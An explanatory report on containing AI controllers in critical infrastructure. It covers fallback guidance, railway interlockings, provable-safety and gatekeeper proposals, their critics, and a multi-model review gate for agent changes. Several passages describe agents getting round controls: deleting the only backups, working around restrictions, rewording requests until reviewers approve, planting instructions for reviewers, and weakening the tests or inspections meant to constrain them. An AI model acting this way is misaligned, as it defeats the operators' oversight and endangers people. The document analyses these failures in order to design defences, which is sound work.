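A nuclear reactor can shut down within seconds, but it still needs cooling afterwards because radioactive material in the fuel keeps producing heat as it decays. This heat is about 6 per cent of full power just after shutdown and about half a per cent a day later. For a reactor with a heat output of 3,000 MW, that is about 180 MW at first and about 15 MW the next day.

At Fukushima, Japan, in 2011, the three running reactors shut down automatically after an earthquake. The tsunami that followed knocked out the power for their cooling systems, and all three cores melted. The rule for starting a shutdown is short, but keeping the reactor safe afterwards can require pumps and power for days.

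Nuclear regulators already require separation between control and protection systems. In the United States, if the two systems share a component, the protection system must still meet every requirement for reliability and independence after that component fails. If a learned controller adjusted the reactor's power using sensors shared with the protection system, the designers would therefore have to show that a bad sensor could not both mislead the controller and prevent a shutdown.

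The nuclear regulators of Britain, Canada and the United States published joint principles for AI in September 2024. They ask developers to consider how serious a failure would be and how much autonomy the AI has, and to apply existing safety engineering principles. One of these is defence in depth, the use of several layers of protection, each good in its own right. A separate protection system therefore makes a learned controller easier to justify, but the controller must still be reliable enough that it seldom needs the protection.

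### What to fall back on

If a plant can't simply stop, something else has to run it when the learned controller fails. In December 2025, agencies from seven countries published guidance on this, CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). CISA is the US cybersecurity agency, and operational technology (OT) means the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. The guidance is voluntary, and several of its recommendations concern the fallback:

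- Every process that uses AI should be able to return to conventional automation or manual control.
- Operators should set thresholds for this return, such as a minimum quality for the AI's outputs.
- They should limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, because of safety concerns and delays.
- They should add the new ways in which the AI can fail, and the steps for bypassing or replacing it, to their existing safety and emergency procedures.

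Human approval works best for slow processes. At Yokkaichi, operators had about 15 minutes between adjustments, enough to consider a recommendation. In Spain, 21 seconds passed between the transformer trip near Granada and the last of the large disconnections. A person who had to approve each response would have been too slow, so a fast process needs an automatic fallback.

Manual control also tends to be hard to sustain. *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (Zorz, 2026) reports on an industrial security survey by the SANS Institute, a training organisation, in which only 15 per cent of respondents said they could fully sustain manual operation beyond 48 hours. Separate SANS figures on water facilities show that 61 per cent had tested and confirmed they could operate manually during an attack, while the rest could not or were unsure. These figures are compatible because a crew that can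 work the valves by hand for an afternoon may not have enough people to do it for a week.

The 15 per cent figure reflects what respondents believe, and it is too pessimistic for some AI failures. A cyberattack can disable all of a plant's automation, whereas a fault in a learned controller may leave the conventional system working. But companies have a reason to introduce learned control where conventional control works poorly. At Yokkaichi, returning to the old method would mean adjusting the valves by hand about 96 times a day.

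Returning a learned controller to service could also take a long time. If a flaw forced ENEOS to repeat its six-month review, operators would have to enter every setting themselves for about 4,400 hours, more than 90 times as long as the 48 hours in the survey. The company could return to an earlier version sooner if that version didn't have the same flaw. If many plants used the same model, they might all need extra operators at the same time.

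As in Simplex, the fallback must also be able to recover from any state the learned controller has put the plant in. Suppose a server room warms by 1°C a minute when its cooling control fails. If the conventional system keeps the room 8°C below the limit, staff have eight minutes to respond. A learned controller that saves energy by running only 2°C below the limit gives them only two minutes. Keeping enough margin for the fallback therefore reduces the energy savings.

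CISA also warns that staff may lose manual skills if they rely on AI. Regular practice is the obvious remedy. If ENEOS ran the column by hand one day in 30, it would give up about a thirtieth of its steam savings and find out each month whether its operators could still do the job.

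## Could such a layer hold a general-purpose AI agent?

An interlocking is possible because a railway uses few kinds of command, each with a known effect, and all of them reach the equipment by one physical path. The small junction with the single-track branch has only twelve routes to request. Each set of points has only two positions, and only the interlocking can command the motors that move them.

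A general-purpose AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that plans its own steps, writes code and uses tools such as a browser or a command line. If its only tool is a button that requests routes, the interlocking constrains it like any other dispatcher. An agent that also has other tools is harder to constrain.

### Testing the three premises

A general-purpose agent isn't limited to a few commands. A 40-character line typed at a command prompt can take about 10⁷⁹ forms (95⁴⁰, with 95 printable characters). The Danish proof covered even more states, about 10⁶⁵¹, but a few rules about locks and sections were enough for all of them. Command lines are harder to cover with a few rules, because two that differ by one character can do completely unrelated things. When the agent writes whole programs, no checker can work out in every case what a program will do. A checker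 can refuse every program it can't prove harmless, but it will then refuse a lot of useful work.

A safety interlock relies on commands having known effects. Moving a set of railway points to reverse does the same thing every day, but the effect of deleting a folder depends on what people keep in it. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to free disk space on a database system. The agent finds a backup folder named "active", misunderstands the name and deletes the contents, which were the database's only current restore points. The command was correctly written and the agent had permission to run it.

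The layer has to be the agent's only path to the equipment, but an agent may hold passwords for several systems, or write a script that later does what a gate has just refused. In October 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude models had sometimes worked around restrictions during evaluations and internal use. Engineers can close many such paths by taking away passwords and network access. But an agent that can't clear a signal might still send a convincing message to a signaller who can override the interlock.

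### Guaranteed safe AI

One response is to demand a proof for whatever the agent does. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a family of such approaches with three components:

- A **world model** describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world.
- A **safety specification** defines which effects are acceptable.
- A **verifier** produces a proof, or a limit on the probability of failure, showing that the AI meets the specification in the world model.

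The toy junction had all three components: the table of updates, the safety properties and the proof by induction. Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would give. Specifications run from level 0 (none) to level 7 (everything people might want in every context). Hand-written rules for a few limited properties, like an interlocking's, are level 3. An agent with many tools can cause many more kinds of harm, so its specification would have to be much broader.

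The world model for a general-purpose agent would often have to include people, and Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both understandable and highly accurate. They suggest allowing for a set of possible behaviours and proving safety for each. The Danish proof does this for the dispatcher by permitting any sequence of requests, and it succeeds because the interlocking can block every dangerous request. But no gate can block what a person does with an agent's advice after reading it, so the proof fails if the model includes readers who misuse harmless advice, and doesn't cover that misuse if the model leaves them out.

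They also give a simple formula for errors in the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε at one in a million and one step a second, this gives about 92 per cent for a day and practically zero for a year. The proof then no longer rules out an accident, though one isn't certain, because many errors in the model would be harmless. To keep the figure at 99 per cent for a year, ε would have to be about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰. One remedy is to approve the agent for a short period and switch to a safe mode unless the verifier approves it again, but a power grid may not have a safe mode.

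### Proofs checked by the equipment

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue in *Provably safe systems* that proof is the only way to guarantee control of AI that matches or exceeds people. No system, however intelligent, can prove something false. Finding a proof may take enormous effort, but a small, simple program can check it. The AI would therefore write ordinary code together with a proof that the code meets its specification, and secure hardware would refuse to run anything without a valid proof, so nobody would have to trust the AI that wrote it.

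Tegmark and Omohundro apply this to a terrorist group that uses AI to design and release a virus. The design software, the DNA synthesis machine, the data-centre chips and the drones would each require their own proof of safety. Putting a gate at each dangerous machine, instead of around the agent, deals with the problem of many paths. A railway interlocking works the same way, since it guards the points no matter who tries to move them. But a railway has to guard only its own points, whereas this proposal needs worldwide industry standards, and an attacker would look for a machine without a gate.

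They want people to keep control of the specification, with AI helping to find gaps in it. A second kind of rule, which they call a provable meta-contract, would govern changes to the first kind, for example by requiring a vote.

### ARIA's gatekeeper

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set out to build something similar for infrastructure. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the original plan for the programme, describes a "gatekeeper" that lets an AI system operate only within agreed limits. The workflow has four steps:

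1. AI models help experts write a mathematical model of the plant and a safety specification, and people review every change to either.
2. Training produces a controller that is easy to verify.
3. Another AI model searches for a proof that the controller meets the specification.
4. A verified checker examines the proof, and the controller goes into service only if it passes.

One sample specification requires a probability below 10⁻⁴ that the controller harms somebody who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. A controller that did nothing during a blackout would satisfy this, so Dalrymple also wants specifications for success at the task. The proposed test cases were balancing electricity grids, managing supply chains, improving clinical trials and allocating mobile-phone channels.

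The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reports that nine British teams were working on applications in a £59 million programme. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes involved.

The programme then changed direction. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general AI models were improving so fast that there was little point in paying teams to train specialised ones for the workflow. ARIA moved the £18 million for that work into tools for writing and checking proofs. The programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, adds that ARIA has dropped the planned second round of applications to physical systems. It is now spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects, ranging from containing AI agents to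 protecting code on Android devices.

Ammann, who took over from Dalrymple as director, also gives a political reason in *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026: timely international agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind gatekeepers had become less likely. Ammann still lists energy and transport as later targets, but the programme ends in 2027.

The programme no longer has the stage that was meant to show a gatekeeper working on physical infrastructure, though not because one failed on a grid. So the best evidence for the idea still comes from much narrower systems, such as interlockings. Cybersecurity could also help physical infrastructure. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall for the internet links that now connect power grids and water systems.

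### What the critics dispute

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that proofs apply to symbols, not to the physical world. Engineers verified the onboard software of the Perseverance Mars lander, but this proved nothing about the landing. About half of Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for about a fifth of the risk, so even perfect software would leave a failure rate of about 40 per cent.

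Biology and people are even harder to model. One of the most advanced cell simulations in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of a specially simplified cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Dickson argues that predicting what a new virus does would require simulating the whole body over years. It would also require measurements nobody can make, since a map of one millionth of a human brain already fills 1.4 petabytes. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds compares such demands to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

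Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) answers that a model can err on the side of caution instead of being exact. To show that a virus can't infect anyone, it may be enough to show that none of its proteins can get it into a human cell. That requires modelling a patch of cell membrane about 100 nanometres in radius, and Ammann considers even this beyond current capabilities. Requiring such a proof would also block some useful gene therapies, just as a track circuit with a broken wire stops trains that could run safely.

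Omohundro, in a comment under Ammann's reply, describes an even simpler gate. A safety board would approve a list of DNA sequences, and the machine would make only those. This closely resembles a route control table. Experts do the biology in advance, so the gate only has to compare a request with the list. However, an agent can't make anything new until the board has considered it.

Cautious models handle imprecise inputs better than false ones. A model that allows for any temperature below 50 degrees doesn't need an exact reading. But the faulty track circuit at Fort Totten reported an occupied section as empty, and adding a margin of error to that report would not have helped. The model has to allow for the sensor being wrong, and the system then needs another way to find the train.

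Dickson also asks how anyone would know that the machine in front of them is the one the proof describes. Railways have the same problem whenever someone opens a wiring cabinet, because the wiring could be changed. They handle it with repeated inspection, and Dickson expects any such guarantee to need the same. An operator can inspect its own plant, but a customer using an AI model over the internet can't inspect the computer running it.

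The two sides disagree less about infrastructure than their language suggests. Dickson accepts that formal verification is worthwhile for the software that runs power plants and waterworks. Ammann recommends the approach for well-understood systems such as grids and supply chains, but considers it unsuitable for chatbots because nobody can formally specify safe conversation. One commenter asks how much economically valuable work would remain if AI could do only tasks that people can formally specify. Quite a lot might remain for an agent that operates valves, but if the agent also negotiates with suppliers and advises staff, the gate would cover only its operation of the valves.

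Even a power grid may be less well understood than it seems. Before the Iberian blackout, some relays were set to trip below the required voltage, so a world model built from the official requirements would have been wrong about when they trip. Dickson expects AI to help with proofs, but doubts it will help soon enough with modelling and specification. The relay settings support that doubt, because someone has to go and measure them.

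### Putting changes to a vote

Companies already let agents change cloud computing infrastructure, meaning the servers, databases and network rules behind online services. He and Yu built a gate for such changes, called Semantic Quorum Assurance:

1. The agent submits a contract, which lists the exact changes it wants and the conditions that must still hold afterwards. It attaches a record of what it observed and which tools it used.
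2. The control system scores how much damage the change could do.
3. It selects a panel of AI reviewers from different model families and with different roles, such as security or database administration. They work in isolation and can't change anything themselves.
4. Each reviewer signs its vote. Approvals count for more if the reviewer has been reliable, and some specialists have a veto.
5. The gate checks the signatures and the choice of panel, and only then makes the change.

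The score starts from the worst single feature of the change:

R_base = max(B × P, γI, λD)

B is the share of the infrastructure affected, P the level of privilege needed, I how irreversible the change is, and D how sensitive the data are. The weights γ and λ are set by the operator. Missing or outdated evidence, U, raises the score, with a weight η:

R = 1 − (1 − R_base)(1 − ηU)

Suppose the agent proposes deleting the backups, with B = 0.2, P = 0.5, I = 1 and D = 0.6, and the weights are γ = 0.9, λ = 0.8 and η = 0.4. Then R_base is the largest of 0.1, 0.9 and 0.48, which is 0.9. If U is 0.5, R rises to 0.92. An average would have given a lower score, because the small share of servers affected would have partly offset the deletion's irreversibility. A higher score means the change needs more approval, from reviewers less likely to make the same mistakes.

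In tests based on 500 scenarios, a single AI reviewer approved 18.5 per cent of unsafe changes, and the panel approved 0.3 per cent. The median delay ranged from 1.45 to 4.12 seconds, depending on the risk. These figures leave out ambiguous scenarios, which would probably give a real panel the most trouble.

### How the vote differs from a proof

He and Yu prove that no change gets through without a valid contract, the right panel and enough signed approvals, provided that every change has to pass through the gate and nobody has stolen its keys. They only estimate whether an approved change is safe, based on how often the reviewers were wrong in tests.

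The gate therefore restores two of the interlocking's premises. The contract gives commands a fixed form, and the cloud's permission system gives them a single path. The effect of a command is still not known, so the gate relies on the panel's opinion instead.

An interlocking blocks the same conflicting route every time, but a panel can reject one version of an unsafe request and approve another. An agent under pressure to finish its task might well keep rewording a request until the panel approves it. If each unsafe request had an independent 0.3 per cent chance of approval, an agent that made 1,000 of them would have a 95 per cent chance of at least one approval. If the agent instead made 1,000 requests a day and 1 per cent were unsafe, the panel would approve an unsafe change about once every 33 days. Even if only one in 100 of those changes did serious harm, the rate of serious harm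 would be slightly above the maximum failure rate that SIL 1 allows.

The estimate also depends on how often the reviewers make the same mistakes. If three independent reviewers each wrongly approve 18.5 per cent of unsafe changes, all three would approve the same unsafe change 0.6 per cent of the time, but three copies of one model could do so 18.5 per cent of the time. He and Yu limit the measured correlation between reviewers, but their measurements come from past cases, and a new kind of attack could mislead every reviewer. An attacker can also hide instructions to the reviewers in the contract or the evidence, whereas an interlocking isn't vulnerable to this because it doesn't interpret text.

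Fixed rules would handle some of these dangers better. For example, a program can check a short rule like "Never delete the last restore point" if it has a reliable list of restore points. The gate can enforce such rules alongside the vote, and an operator who turns each newly found danger into a rule will gradually depend less on the panel.

### When the agent also works on the safety layer

An agent that can run a railway can probably also draft the safety layer's configuration data, write its tests and plan its maintenance, and a company that pays for the agent will want it to do all three. The agent then helps build the layer that is supposed to constrain it, whereas the discussion so far has treated the two as separate.

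This can go wrong without any bad intent. Suppose an agent drafts the data for the toy junction and leaves "section empty" out of the rule for clearing a signal, because it assumes that the locks already cover this. If it also writes the tests, it will probably make the same assumption and test only that the two signals are never both clear, so the faulty junction will pass. If the same agent then dispatches the trains, it may come to rely on the missing check, since a signal that clears early saves time.

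An agent could also weaken the interlock's protection less obviously, through maintenance. If it schedules both trains and inspections, it can gain capacity by postponing a test of the track circuits, but faults then stay hidden for longer. The configuration data is unchanged and the interlocking proof still holds, but one of its assumptions has become less reliable.

Zheng and colleagues recommend using AI models to draft specifications but never as the authority that validates them. Other tools should check each draft for consistency, trace it back to a requirement and compare it with how the system actually behaves. CLEARSY's work with Claude on ETCS data follows this pattern. For an agent that also operates the plant, the separation has to go further:

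| Work | What the operating agent may do | Who or what decides |
|---|---|---|
| Movements and settings | request them | the safety layer |
| Configuration data | report suspected errors | a prover, then an independent engineer |
| Safety properties and tests | suggest additions | people who did not write the data |
| Inspections | propose earlier dates | maintenance engineers, who alone can postpone them |
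| Overrides, keys and software updates | nothing | authorised staff |

A different agent can draft the data and the tests, but a second copy of the same model shouldn't count as a second person. He and Yu assume that reviewers from one model family may share all their failures unless measurements show otherwise. CENELEC's rule that designers can't verify their own software is also meant to guard against shared failures. A railway that gave both jobs to one model would keep the roles separate on paper but lose most of that protection.

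Technical permissions have to enforce the table, because telling an agent not to edit a file is weaker protection than denying it access. The layer should load new data only if it is signed with a key that no agent can use, and the signature should cover the exact version the engineer reviewed. Otherwise an agent could change the file between approval and installation.

People can realistically review changes to the safety layer because it changes so rarely. An engineer can spend days checking a single change to an interlocking's configuration data. If an agent makes 500 changes a day and each takes five minutes to check, reviewing a day's changes takes almost 42 hours, and reviewers under that load will start approving changes without reading them.
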